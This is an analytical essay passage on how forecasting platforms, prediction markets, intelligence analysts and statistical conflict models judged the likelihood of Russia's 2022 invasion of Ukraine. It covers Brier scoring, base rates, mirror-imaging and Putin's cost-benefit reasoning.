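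On Metaculus, 133 forecasters answered *If Russia invades Ukraine in 2022, when will the invasion be acknowledged* (johnnycaffeine, 2022). Their median answer was 25 February, one day after Russia attacked. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the question stayed open until it resolved, so forecasters could revise their answers as the signs became obvious. Polymarket traders might also have looked well informed about dates if they had only had to name one at the last moment.

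### Scoring the forecasts

Brier scores, where lower is better, give a rough comparison of these series. The Metaculus forecast of 35% on 12 December scores (1 − 0.35)², or about 0.42. The 52% on 18 January scores 0.23, the 65% on 12 February scores 0.12, and the 89% on 22 February scores 0.01. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 each time.

A single day's score depends heavily on which day we choose, so an average is fairer. If the Metaculus forecast moved in a straight line between the dates in the table, its average score from 12 December to the invasion was about 0.26, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

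Metaculus reached almost the same result with its own logarithmic scale, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0. The community forecast, which combines participants' answers, scored −6.1. A forecaster who said 48% every day would have earned the same score, so the community forecast was no better than a coin toss. On Metaculus's other measure, which compares forecasters with one another, it scored 7.6, so pooling the answers did improve on the average participant's performance.

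Graubard did much better. His 62% forecast on 1 January scores 0.14, and his 88% forecast a month later scores 0.01. From 1 February to the invasion, his score averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.16 for Metaculus. Insight Prediction's 22% on 14 February scores 0.61, and its 78% on the eve of the invasion scores 0.05.

Good Judgment Open scored users' forecasts of the scale of the invasion by adding the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all four possible answers, so scores ran from 0 (best) to 2. It then compared each person with the median participant. The leader on Nick-Nolan's question beat the median by 1.12. No score can be below 0, so the median must have averaged at least 1.12 while the leader was forecasting, which is worse than the 0.75 that giving each answer 25% would have scored.

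To score as badly as 1.12, a person must give the correct answer a probability of about 25% or less. So for at least part of those eight weeks, the typical participant put the chance of an invasion reaching beyond Donbas at about 25% or less. That is well below the even odds on Metaculus, probably in large part because this question asked about the size of the attack.

Brier scores can also make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. On Polymarket, Fan and colleagues tested warnings that an event would happen within seven days. Warnings based on all the deadlines together scored 0.033, and those based on a single contract scored 0.062. Both look excellent next to the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But an event followed within a week in only 3.9% of cases, so always forecasting 3.9% would have scored about 0.038, which is better than the single contract and only slightly worse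 than the full set of deadlines.

The same warning applies to people who predict that wars will not start. That forecast is right in most crises, so a long run of good scores is little evidence of whether the forecaster would recognise the exception. Fan and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish the share of events that prices predicted, as well as overall accuracy.

### Why the forecasts moved slowly

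Most forecasters had other jobs. De Neufville told 80,000 Hours that organisations like Good Judgment had tried to do forecasting "a little bit on the cheap", with volunteers who received gift cards or small fees. People with full-time work and children did not always revise their answers when the news changed, and a combined forecast will lag behind events if many of the answers in it are a week or two old. The forecast counts are consistent with infrequent revision. INFER's 174 forecasters made 736 forecasts in about 11 weeks, or just over four each, and those on Good Judgment Open averaged just under six in eight weeks.

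Graubard spent hours on his first forecast, and by the end was working on the question for eight or nine hours a day. He thought this helped him most by showing him what each side wanted and what it would give up to get it. He wanted to know whether Zelenskyy would accept the autonomy for Donbas that the second Minsk agreement required, whether Washington would make concessions on European security, and whether it would credibly commit itself to Ukraine's defence. When the talks failed, he knew which way to move his forecast. He thought other forecasters had no such model for making sense of so much information, partly because they lacked the time.

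He had learned how much Minsk mattered from a journalist who did not expect an invasion. That is a good reason to read people one disagrees with, but a volunteer with half an hour to spare will seldom do so.

Forecasters may also have held back out of respect for the crowd. The combined forecast is usually better than any one person's, so users who disagree with it have good reason to doubt themselves. Graubard said it could be hard to break away when Metaculus showed 10% and you believed 80%. But if everyone defers to the combined forecast, it will reflect too little of what they know. If all the users on a site privately moved from 50% to 80%, but each entered a number halfway between 80% and the 50% on the screen, the site would show 65%, which is lower than any user's own estimate.

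A few traders could hold down the price in a prediction market. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes a post in which Douglas Campbell, the economist who founded Insight Prediction, explained his site's low price. The market handled nearly $400,000 in trades, but one large trader had bought the vast majority of the "No" shares, and possibly all of them by the end. Campbell admitted that he could have moved the price himself but didn't. He added that other traders had also done too little, and that someone who made $20,000 could have made $200,000.

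A very wrong price can keep away the people who could profit by correcting it. *Mantic Monday* reported a price of 22% on a site its author had never heard of, and he was too suspicious to invest. *Interlude* advised discretion with both real-money markets, because Insight Prediction was new and Futuur had few users. The problem continued after the invasion. In March, Insight Prediction's traders gave Russian troops a 52% chance of entering Kyiv, while Metaculus users gave 92% on an almost identical question.

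The rise in the forecasts is weaker evidence of slow updating than it might seem. A forecaster who expects to say 65% next week should say 65% now. *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) used a similar argument about the first weeks of the war, when forecasts for Kyiv moved in Ukraine's favour day after day, and suggested that forecasters might be biased against updating. But forecasts of an event that happens must eventually rise to 100%, even if every forecaster uses each piece of news perfectly. To show a bias, we would also need to check whether forecasts for crises that ended peacefully fell just as predictably.

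### Whether 40% was a mistake

Graubard said a 33% forecast two weeks before the invasion was probably wrong, though he acknowledged that only a long track record could prove it. The invasion happened only once, and a well-calibrated forecaster, whose 40% forecasts come true about 40% of the time, could have given it a 40% chance.

The invasion can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. At the start of February, Graubard gave it an 88% chance and Metaculus users gave it 49%, so the outcome supports his forecast over theirs by a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 (88% divided by 49%). Someone who had thought the two equally trustworthy should now put the chance that his was the better forecast at about 64%. Someone who had trusted the Metaculus crowd five times as much, because of its longer record, should still trust it nearly three times as much.

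Had Russia not invaded, the evidence would have pointed more strongly the other way. Metaculus users had given that outcome a 51% chance and Graubard had given it 12%, a ratio of more than four to one in their favour. A confident forecast is penalised more when it is wrong, and De Neufville asked whether Graubard's final forecasts, of 96% or 99%, left enough room for things nobody had thought of. Graubard himself wondered whether moving from 96% to 99% had been worth 40 hours of work. By the Brier score it wasn't, since the gain was about 0.0015.

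Graubard's forecasts were above Metaculus's throughout February, but they don't count as separate pieces of evidence because they all concerned a single decision by Putin. Graubard would need five or six separate events, with the same gap between the forecasts and an outcome in his favor each time, before the ratio passed 20 to 1. He is also an unusual case because people remember him for being right. Among more than a thousand forecasters, a few will be at 88% in early February for poor reasons, and they will also look perceptive after an invasion.

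The likelihood ratio counts much more heavily against the confident sceptics. It favours Metaculus users, at 49%, over someone who had said 5% by nearly ten to one. This is the strongest case for the platforms, whose users rated the danger higher than many commentators did. Their even odds were far more useful than the assurances coming from Paris, Berlin and Kyiv, because anyone who believed in a 50% chance of a major war had every reason to prepare for it.

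Whether a forecast was a mistake also depends on what the forecaster could have known at the time. In mid-December, 35% was reasonable. Troops were in place, but the United States was saying that Putin had not decided, and he had backed down from a similar build-up that spring. Even odds were defensible in mid-January, while talks continued. The 45% on 11 February is much harder to defend. By then Washington and NATO had rejected Russia's main demands, Russian troops were in Belarus within reach of Kyiv, and Britain and the United States had described a plan to replace the Ukrainian government. All of this was public, and Graubard had used it to reach 88% ten days earlier.

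## How much weight the past deserved

A few weeks after the invasion, Emmanuel Macron said that Putin had surprised European leaders by breaking with the "linearity" of the long conflict with Ukraine. *Why the Ukraine War Caught Europe by Surprise* (Datawar, 2022) cites the remark in a critique of forecasts that extend past trends into the future. Forecasters who do this too readily have a status-quo bias, meaning they overestimate the probability that things will stay as they are. But things usually do stay as they are, so missing one war is not enough to show that a forecaster has this bias.

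### Why expecting no war is usually right

Most crises end without a full-scale war, and most events that people worry about enough to bet on don't happen either. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of the yes/no markets settled on Polymarket by September 2026, on all subjects, ended in "No". Polymarket had advertised that its prices one month before settlement were 90.4% accurate, counting a market as correct if its price was on the right side of 50%. Someone who knew nothing about the events would have been right about 74% of the time by always answering "No".

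Accuracy of this kind hides the failures that matter most, because a person who always predicts peace will have a respectable accuracy while missing every war. Fan and colleagues prefer to measure recall, which is, of the events that happened, the share that traders had priced at 50% or higher. A week before the American strike on Iran in February 2026, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would come by various dates. Traders had priced all seven that ended in "No" below 50%, but only eight of the 18 that ended in "Yes" above it.

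### The false alarm of spring 2021

The doubters also had a recent example. In late November 2021, Good Morning America reminded its audience that there had been a similar scare that spring, when "it turned out Putin was bluffing".

American officials had been alarmed that spring too. According to the Taipei Times, they had intelligence that Putin might use his annual speech on 21 April to make the case for military action in Ukraine. Biden called him about a week before the speech and proposed the summit they held in June. The speech was much milder than expected, and the next day the Russian army announced that its exercises were over. When the Americans raised the alarm again in the autumn, sceptics could reasonably ask what had changed. RUSI notes that critics of the later public warnings cited the story of the boy who cried wolf.

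In the spring crisis, Russia massed troops and then did not attack, which made troops alone weaker evidence of an invasion. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Tensions Between Russia and Ukraine* (December 2021) described the autumn build-up as a continuation of the spring one, because nearly all the equipment had stayed close to Ukraine. It was therefore too early to treat the spring as a finished crisis in which Putin had chosen peace.

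The second build-up was also much larger. Muzyka (2022) estimates that Russia had 20 to 25 battalion tactical groups near Ukraine before March 2021, and four or five times as many by the end of January 2022, far more than any exercise could explain. That implies at least 80. Kofman counted 65 to 70 at the time, but even that is about three times the earlier figure. Western intelligence officials told the New Statesman that Russia had this time put a lot of effort into "not just the teeth but the tail", meaning the supplies and support an army needs to keep fighting.

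Some CIA analysts later concluded that Putin had most likely decided on a full-scale invasion in the first half of 2020. If so, the build-up in spring 2021 was not simply a bluff. But they inferred that date in hindsight, from events such as his constitutional changes and his isolation during the pandemic, and it does not fit easily with Burns's view in November 2021 that Putin had not made an irreversible decision. Nobody outside the Kremlin can yet say whether the spring build-up was a bluff, a rehearsal or preparation for an attack that Putin put off.

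### Which past to count

A forecaster's initial estimate of the chance of invasion depended on which past cases they compared it with. Rao (2026) argues in *Revenge of the Experts* that the most obvious comparison, all pairs of countries in a given year, is almost useless. Most pairs have no dispute and no troops facing each other, so invasions are very rare among them and nearly every warning looks alarmist.

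Rao prefers the International Crisis Behavior data, which cover crises since the end of the First World War. A case enters the data when leaders see a serious threat, have limited time to respond, and think fighting is a real possibility. Rao's figures for several groups of crises appear below, with Saradzhyan's count of Putin's decisions for comparison.

| Comparison group | Outcome counted | How often |
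|---|---|---|
| All pairs of countries in a year | War | Almost never |
| Crises since 1945 | Full-scale war | 17% |
| Crises since 1945 that began with a mobilisation, show of force or similar move | Serious clashes or full-scale war | About 19% |
| Crises since 1945 that began with violence | Serious clashes or full-scale war | About 61% |
| Crises in which leaders saw an existential threat | Serious clashes or full-scale war | About 69% |
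| Seven occasions when Putin probably considered sending troops abroad | Troops sent | 43% |

The winter crisis fits several rows of the table. A forecaster who thought it began with the build-up would start from about 19%, and one who thought it began with the fighting of 2014 would start from 61%. One who believed that Putin or the Ukrainians saw their country's existence at stake would start from 69%. Each choice is defensible, and the choice probably affected the forecast more than any later calculation.

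The 19% is also too high as an estimate of the risk of full-scale war, because it includes serious clashes. Across all crises since 1945, about a quarter reached serious clashes and 17% reached full-scale war, so war accounts for roughly 40% of the two together. If the same proportion holds for crises that began with a mobilisation, about 8% became full-scale wars. Rao doesn't publish that figure, and the proportion could differ for these crises. Crises that began with words, or with political or economic moves, escalated slightly more often (23%) than those that began with troops, which also favours the doubters.

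How researchers select and label cases also changes the rates. Many count only disputes in which soldiers died, to remove trivial ones. *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!*, from the University of Alabama, objects that this leaves out the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Berlin Blockade but keeps a 1965 clash between Turkish and Syrian forces over a stray herd of sheep. Datawar reports that the Peace Research Institute Oslo classified Russia's 2008 intervention in Georgia as a civil war between the Georgian government and South Ossetia. An analyst who searched those data for Russian wars against neighbouring states would have missed the most recent example before Ukraine.

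Russia's own record seems the most relevant comparison, but people drew opposite lessons from it. GZERO Media (2021) argued in November that Russia had moved in 2014 into areas with large ethnic Russian populations, where many people were eager for Moscow to "rescue" them, and that no other region of Ukraine was like that, so the earlier successes were no guide to a wider invasion. *I Was Wrong About Ukraine*, by a forecaster who had not expected the war, later argued that Putin had taken bigger and bigger gambles, in Chechnya, Georgia and Ukraine, and that each had paid off.

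These two arguments are compatible because GZERO Media was describing how hard an invasion would be, while the later article was about how willing Putin was to try one. The lesson about his willingness was more useful for forecasting his decision, though three small or quick successes are weak evidence that he would attack Kyiv.

The build-up was also more open than in 2014. Russia had taken Crimea almost overnight, but now, as the New Statesman pointed out, it was spending weeks preparing in full view. Russia could not have hidden an army this large, so the visible preparations were evidence against a repeat of Crimea but little evidence either way about a full-scale invasion. Some people nevertheless took the loss of surprise as a reason to doubt an attack.

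The superforecaster Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours that he wished he had looked up a base rate in the databases of past wars. He added that it would have been hard to apply because Ukraine was so much larger than the places where Russia had intervened before. Clay Graubard said he had relied heavily on base rates at first and gave more weight to the details of the case as he spent more time on it.

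Graubard also asked whether the 20 or so years when the United States was the only superpower were the right period over which to count invasions. If several great powers now compete, invasions may be more common than they were then. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a short, peaceful record, but it is less useful for forecasting, because Graubard's evidence that the period had ended included the invasion of Ukraine.

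### Low priors and weak readings of the evidence

A forecaster can miss an event by starting with too low a prior probability or by giving too little weight to later evidence. Bayes' rule separates the two mistakes. It multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if Russia were going to attack than if it were not.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an analyst ignores the build-up at first and gives a full-scale invasion in the coming year a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. If everything she then learns, including the build-up, is 20 times more likely if an invasion is coming than if it isn't, the odds become 20 to 49, a probability of about 29%. If the evidence is 100 times more likely, the odds become 100 to 49, or about 67%.

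So a forecaster can start with a low prior and still make a good forecast. The same analyst would still put the chance of an attack below 10% at the end only if she thought the evidence was less than about five and a half times as likely before a real attack as before a bluff.

An analyst who starts from Rao's crises should count the build-up only to the extent that it was bigger than usual, because the crises that began with a mobilisation already include troop movements. But the starting probability is much higher, at 8%, so further evidence that is only ten times likelier before an attack than when no attack follows is enough to raise it to about 47%.

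Some doubters clearly gave the evidence too little weight. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed de Neufville and Graubard for 80,000 Hours, recalled thinking that a real threat would look identical to a bluff, so nobody could tell them apart until Russian troops entered Ukraine. That amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, at which no amount of evidence changes the forecast.

De Neufville had come to doubt this in February. The Russians were moving blood supplies and changing their rules on conscripts, and if this was a bluff, he said, it was "a really good bluff". In *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, Dylan and Maguire (2022) similarly ask why Russia would mobilise spare ammunition and other support on such a scale for show. A senior British defence intelligence official told the Taipei Times that "you had to work really quite hard" to find another explanation for the troop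 movements.

Modern Diplomacy's *Russia’s Potential Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) said on 14 January that there was "no hard evidence" of a planned invasion, though it urged Western governments to prepare for the worst. American officials had described Russian plans to reporters more than a month earlier. A reader might have distrusted those officials, but their account was still evidence, and requiring certainty was too strict.

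In The Dupuy Institute's *So Is Russia going to actually attack Ukraine?* (22 January 2022), the author said he would become "very concerned" if Russia had more than 300,000 troops in the area. He counted a little over 100,000. He also thought February was too cold for an attack and noted that Russia had lost the advantage of surprise. A threshold like this ignores information, since the first 100,000 troops should have raised his estimate of the risk, even if the next 200,000 would have raised it more.

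The doubters' best defence on this point is that the signs were not independent. Suppose each of five signs is two and a half times as likely when a real attack is coming as when it is not. If the signs are otherwise unrelated, all five together are about 98 times as likely before an attack, and a 2% prior probability of attack rises to about 67%. But if any bluff thorough enough to produce one sign would produce all five, the other four add nothing, and the probability rises only to about 5%. Tanks, tents and field hospitals all come with a large exercise, so counting each as a separate warning would exaggerate the danger.

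This defence was much stronger in December than in late January. A large exercise does not require lists of Ukrainians to intern or a secret plan to seize Hostomel airport. People relying on public material knew less about these plans, and could fairly have used a smaller likelihood ratio than officials who had received the briefings. Governments that had been briefed could defend a prior of 2% more easily than the conclusion that Russia would not try to take Kyiv. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, that prior would have given them a 29% probability of war, which is more than high enough to justify preparing for one, even if they still thought it unlikely.

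### What statistical models could predict

Statistical models of conflict apply base rates systematically, and several were already running in 2021. One of the best known, the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS) of Uppsala University and PRIO, combines the results of many models to make monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. It did not cover Ukraine. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), dated three months after the invasion, still restricted its forecasts to Africa and the Middle East. These regions had suffered about 90% of the world's conflict deaths over the previous 20 years, so the choice of regions also reflected past conflict.

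Wider coverage might not have helped much. Between 1990 and 2020, 87.5% of monthly country observations had no deaths from fighting between a government and an armed opponent. A country with deaths one month usually had deaths the next, so recent violence is a very strong predictor. In 2020, the ViEWS team held a contest to predict changes in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even the most sophisticated entries failed to anticipate outbreaks in previously peaceful places. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) says that the tremendous progress of the past decade was in predicting whether existing conflicts will continue.

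Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how quickly the risk of conflict falls after fighting stops. They counted any month with at least one death as conflict. The monthly chance that conflict will restart is close to 40% just after it ends, 0.5% after two years without deaths, and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict. Mueller and Rauh's "hard problem" is predicting the rest, which occur in countries with no recent violence.

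They tried to solve it with more than four million newspaper articles. Their program sorts the words into topics, then feeds each country's mix of topics and its history of violence into a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The trees tend to divide countries by past violence first, then use the news to distinguish among the less violent ones. Topics with no obvious link to war can be informative, because a drop in coverage of trade or business may mean a country is becoming more dangerous.

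The website conflictforecast.org has published forecasts made this way every month since July 2021, seven months before the invasion. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics*, tested how well the system predicts armed conflict within a year in countries that have had at least five years of peace. When they set the alarm to catch 20% of outbreaks, about four in five alarms were false. Guessing would have done much worse, since only a few per cent of such countries have an outbreak in a year.

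Ukraine, however, was already in conflict, because fighting in Donbas had never stopped, so it did not pose the hard problem of predicting a new outbreak. The danger was that a small war would become a huge one. Mueller and colleagues have a separate model for escalation, which about halved the error of a no-change forecast at medium levels of violence but reduced it by only 11% at the highest. They state that they "do not predict external wars like invasions of one country by another". Neither their system nor ViEWS therefore gave a probability of a Russian invasion before February 2022.

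Other methods seem to offer earlier warning. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes research in which the number of news reports about conflict predicted a war between states within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. But the surge in news about Ukraine in April 2021 could easily have set off a false alarm.

*An early warning system for emerging markets* (2024) finds two sudden changes in the behaviour of the Russian stock market, three months and one month before the invasion. The analysis was done after the invasion. The earlier change came in late November 2021, when American warnings were reaching the newspapers. Traders may have been reacting to those warnings, in which case the market gave forecasters little additional information.

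Datawar objects more broadly that such methods leave out rare events because they are rare, however serious they would be. This is fair criticism of a model that gives only one number. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths might mean a minor skirmish or a 1% chance of 120 deaths, and a government needs to know which. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked entrants in their newer contest to give probabilities for many different death tolls. ViEWS has since added Ukraine, and PRIO reports that it projects about 28,300 battle deaths there in 2026, among the highest totals in the world. But models were already good at predicting that an existing war would continue.

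### Disbelief and caution

Huw Dylan, a historian of intelligence at King's College London, told the Taipei Times that analysts have long been unwilling to predict dramatic breaks with the past. He gave two reasons. The first was that people could not imagine a major land war in 21st-century Europe, so they thought it unlikely. The second was that scepticism is safer for the forecaster, because if you predict something enormous, "you've got more to answer for if you get it wrong".

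The first reason is a bias in what analysts believe, and the second is an incentive to understate the risk they see. An analyst with the bias thinks the chance of war is 10%, while one responding to the incentive may think it is 60% and still write that war is unlikely.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a false alarm would do three times as much damage to an analyst's career as a missed war, because most of his colleagues would miss the war too and share the blame. He is then better off warning only if he thinks war is at least 75% likely. But his government should want a warning at about 5% if being unprepared for a war would do it 20 times as much harm as preparing for one that never came.

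Mueller and Rauh build this kind of trade-off into their system. The more damage a war would do, the lower the risk at which a government should act, but it should act less often if its measures are ineffective or its forecasts imprecise. Analysts are unlikely to apply the government's threshold if their intelligence service punishes them according to a different one.

Incentives can also encourage warnings. After the chaotic withdrawal from Kabul, the White House had reason to fear being unprepared again. American analysts also knew how the false claims about Iraqi weapons had damaged their agencies, which should have made them more cautious about Ukraine. They still warned of an invasion, so the fear of a false alarm was not decisive in Washington.

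To tell disbelief from caution, we need to know what people thought when they had nothing to lose by saying it. Davlikanova and Kompantseva cite an anonymous survey of political analysts, carried out less than a year before the invasion, in which only one analyst predicted it. Because anonymity removed most of the risk to their reputations, the result suggests real disbelief, but the survey may have taken place before the autumn build-up, when disbelief was reasonable. The forecasting platforms provide a second test. Their users had no intelligence careers to protect, yet they still gave an invasion only about even odds in early February.

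People's actions are also evidence of what they believed. The German intelligence chief's decision to stay in Kyiv on the eve of the invasion is hard to explain as career caution. Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, set his alarm that night for six because he was due to fly to the front line in Donbas with the Baltic foreign ministers. Olena Zelenska, the president's wife, had not packed an emergency suitcase. Yet Zelenskyy had told the Polish and Lithuanian presidents that day that they might never see him alive again, so a failure to prepare does not always show that people thought an invasion unlikely.

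The evidence for caution is stronger among lower-ranking officials in Kyiv. Some were uneasy but kept quiet because they thought it safest to agree with the president. Military intelligence officers believed the danger was real enough to prepare for, but they disguised their preparations as training because they did not think it was safe to say so.

Many outside commentators did not hedge. Luttwak and Inozemtsev ridiculed or dismissed the idea of an invasion, although calling it unlikely but possible would have protected their reputations if it happened. They therefore probably meant what they wrote.

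For the French and German services, the best evidence would be their internal drafts from January and February 2022. If analysts gave an attack on Kyiv a substantial chance and their superiors removed that estimate before the assessments reached ministers, caution was to blame. If the drafts were as sceptical as the final versions, the analysts either doubted that Russia would attack Kyiv or had already learned not to warn of it, and only anonymous estimates from the same weeks could show which.

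## Whether the decision to invade was irrational

Most people who doubted that Russia would invade thought an invasion would be a mistake. They were right, but they treated this as strong evidence that Putin would not order one, an error critics usually call mirror-imaging. After the invasion, some people called Putin irrational. If he was, forecasters could not have learned much by thinking about his interests, but if he was rational and badly misinformed, they could have done better by asking what he believed.

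### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging usually means filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that another country will do what the United States would do in its place. This definition comes from the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

Heuer gives two examples. In 1977 American intelligence found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, and many analysts dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear bomb would be useful. In 1998 analysts assumed that fear of American economic sanctions would keep India's new government from testing nuclear weapons, but India tested them anyway. Many forecasters later expected the threat of sanctions to restrain Putin too.

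The superforecaster Robert de Neufville made this kind of error in January 2022, when a co-host on his podcast asked him whether Russia would invade. He told 80,000 Hours that his answer was basically, "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He called this a forecasting error and compared it to mirror-imaging, but he partly defended it. People generally try to do smart things, he said, and it would be "really hard to forecast anything" if you imagined they might do something random at any time.

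Heuer would partly agree. He accepts that mirror-imaging may be the only option when analysts can't find out what the other side is thinking, but says they should never put much confidence in the result. By that standard, "probably not" was a reasonable first guess. It became a mistake as Russia prepared for war in ways that were hard to explain as a bluff.

Heuer also describes a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five attacks that intelligence services failed to foresee. In 1941, for example, the Americans believed that Japan wanted to avoid war because it recognised their military superiority. Whenever reports of enemy preparations contradicted a belief like this, analysts kept the belief. Ben-Zvi wanted them to give the preparations more weight. But he studied only cases that ended in an attack, so his work can't show how many false alarms his advice would cause. It might have caused one in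 the spring of 2021.

The charge of mirror-imaging fits some doubters better than others. Greene and Robertson, for instance, drew on years of research into how Putin kept power rather than assuming he wanted what a Western leader would want.

Many Russians also thought an invasion made no sense. The head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' centre for Ukrainian research warned that Ukraine would become "another Afghanistan". *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk* (Tuncdogan, 2025) quotes Andrei Kortunov, who ran a foreign policy institute in Moscow, as seeing no grounds to expect an invasion because "the losses would be huge". These people knew how Russians think, but they wrongly assumed that Putin saw the costs as other well-informed people did.

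Clay Graubard, who forecast the invasion much better, also imagined himself in Putin's place, telling friends beforehand that if he were Putin, he did not think it would be irrational to invade. Heuer warns against this kind of reasoning, but it helped Graubard, partly because he shared one of Putin's misjudgements. He did not expect the United States to involve itself so deeply in Ukraine's defence. De Neufville's forecast of the decision was worse partly because he judged the consequences better. He expected "a massive response from Europe", which was one reason he doubted that Putin would attack.

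Hindsight also makes it easy to judge the doubters too harshly. CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* points out that critics who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how well they would have done. If Putin had sent his troops home, the doubters' reasoning about the drawbacks of invading would have looked like good judgement.

### Risk acceptance and misplaced certainty

Jonas Driedger and Mikhail Polianskii had also thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, largely because of what Russia stood to lose. In *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, they tried to explain why they and so many others had been wrong. They reviewed prominent English-language forecasts made between late 2021 and the start of the invasion, along with some by Russian experts. The forecasters included scholars of how wars start, military specialists at think tanks, and experts on Russia and Eastern Europe.

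Most of these forecasts relied on what Driedger and Polianskii call utility-based thinking, which assumes that leaders choose the option with the best balance of expected benefits and harms. They found that the forecasters were right about how much Russia would suffer, and right that the Russian government had plenty of information pointing to this. But the forecasters underestimated two things.

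One was risk acceptance, which means preferring a gamble to a sure outcome of the same expected value. In a dispute, a risk-acceptant leader is more willing to gamble on whether the other side will resist his threats, and on how damaging the war will be if it does. In separate research, Driedger found that Russia had accepted more and more risk in its military operations since the mid-2000s, peaking in 2022.

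This finding explains less than it seems to, because the 2022 invasion is itself the main evidence of extreme risk acceptance. Before then, forecasters had only a few smaller operations to go on, along with assassinations and cyberattacks abroad. Driedger and Polianskii accept that the assassinations and cyberattacks could have been calculated boldness. Nobody had measured the trend in risk acceptance before 2022.

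The other was misplaced certainty, a leader's belief that an outcome is more predictable and less damaging than it is. The evidence for this is better. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, and Western governments froze them as soon as the war began. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov then said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. A government that expected them would surely have moved more of its money first.

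Putin had some grounds for this belief. The sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea cost Russia an estimated 2.5% to 3% of its annual GDP, but they largely spared oil and gas. A new gas pipeline project between Russia and Germany began a year later. American intelligence chiefs said Putin also doubted Europe would respond forcefully in 2022 because energy prices were high that winter and politics were changing in France and Germany.

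Before the invasion, much more research suggested that Russia would be cautious than that it would take large risks. Scholars had described a corrupt elite with profits to protect, a military that often used covert methods to limit its risks, and a government determined to survive. Driedger and Polianskii suspect that forecasters relied too much on these patterns because they came easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. One forecaster wrote that the Russian government had "a clear understanding of the risks on the ground", which its past behaviour suggested but did not prove. Forecasters who considered several causes and stated their assumptions did better.

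Driedger and Polianskii conclude that cost-benefit reasoning did not cause the misjudgment, because a cost-benefit calculation can include both risk acceptance and false beliefs.

### How one rule can give opposite answers

An example with invented numbers shows why they could be right. Suppose Putin values a successful invasion at +50, a failed one at −100, and not invading at 0. He invades if the expected value of invading is above 0.

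If he thinks the chance of success is 20%, the expected value is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 100 = −70, so he does not invade. If he thinks it is 90%, the expected value is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = +35, so he invades. His goals and decision rule are the same in both cases, and he invades if he thinks the chance of success is above about 67%.

Many people who doubted that Russia would invade put its chance of success at something like 20% and assumed that Putin had done the same. They could have expected an invasion without thinking him irrational if they had considered that he might be much more optimistic than they were.

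The example also shows that risk acceptance and misplaced certainty partly compete as explanations. A leader who believes he has a 90% chance of success can invade without being unusually willing to take risks, while one who knows his chance is 20% must be extremely willing, because he has to accept an expected loss of 70. Both factors may have been present, and Driedger and Polianskii say they reinforced each other, but the surer Putin was of an easy win, the less his risk acceptance explains the decision to invade.

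Analysts can use a calculation this flexible to explain almost any decision afterwards, because they can always choose beliefs and values that make the decision look sensible. To forecast with it, they need separate evidence of what Putin believed and wanted.

### Whether Putin had good reason to expect success

A leader can act sensibly on a belief that is itself foolish. Mark Cancian argues in CSIS's *Putin’s Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* that Putin's beliefs were reasonable too. He lists five assumptions behind the invasion that proved wrong but, he says, had solid pre-war evidence behind them:

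- Ukraine was too divided to resist effectively. In pre-war polls, 67% of Ukrainians thought the country was heading in the wrong direction, and 40% said they would not defend it.
- Zelenskyy was a weak leader. He was a former comedian with no military record, and his approval rating was about 31%.
- Russia's armed forces were highly effective. Russia had reformed them after a clumsy victory in Georgia, and they had since done well in Crimea and Syria.
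- Ukraine's armed forces were weak. They had performed poorly in 2014, and almost all their equipment dated from the Soviet era.
- Western military aid would be slow and limited. American efforts to train local forces had failed in Syria and Afghanistan.

Cancian thinks calling Putin deluded is comforting because it excuses analysts for being surprised. He also says the outcome was close, and that Russia might have succeeded if Zelenskyy had fled or if Russian troops had secured Hostomel airport in the first days.

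Each assumption was defensible, but Putin's plan relied on several of them at once. If five unrelated assumptions each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59%, which is too low to justify invading in the example above. The real assumptions were related, since a divided Ukraine would also have had a weaker army, and the plan might have survived one or two mistakes. Still, a careful planner would have seen that the whole plan was far riskier than any single part of it.

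Russia's own research also gave Putin reasons to worry. Its domestic security service, the FSB, commissioned surveys across Ukraine in February 2022. Nick Reynolds and Jack Watling saw the survey documents and describe them in RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*. Only 27% of Ukrainians trusted the presidency, and 40% said they would not defend the country, the same share Cancian gives. About half of those who would not fight planned to "adapt and survive".

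But 68% supported the army, and 51% thought it could repel an invasion. The people who would not fight lived disproportionately in the south and east. Kyiv, the city Russia most needed to take, was very different. People there had high trust in civil society and volunteer groups.

These surveys are hard to reconcile with the Russian estimate that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. If 40% said they would not defend Ukraine, as many as 60% might. Fewer people fight than tell a pollster they will, and some respondents may have been undecided, but the gap between 60% and 10% is very large. Even 10% looked like too many for the Russian force to handle, so Putin's planners probably also assumed that Ukraine's government would fall before many of those people could organise.

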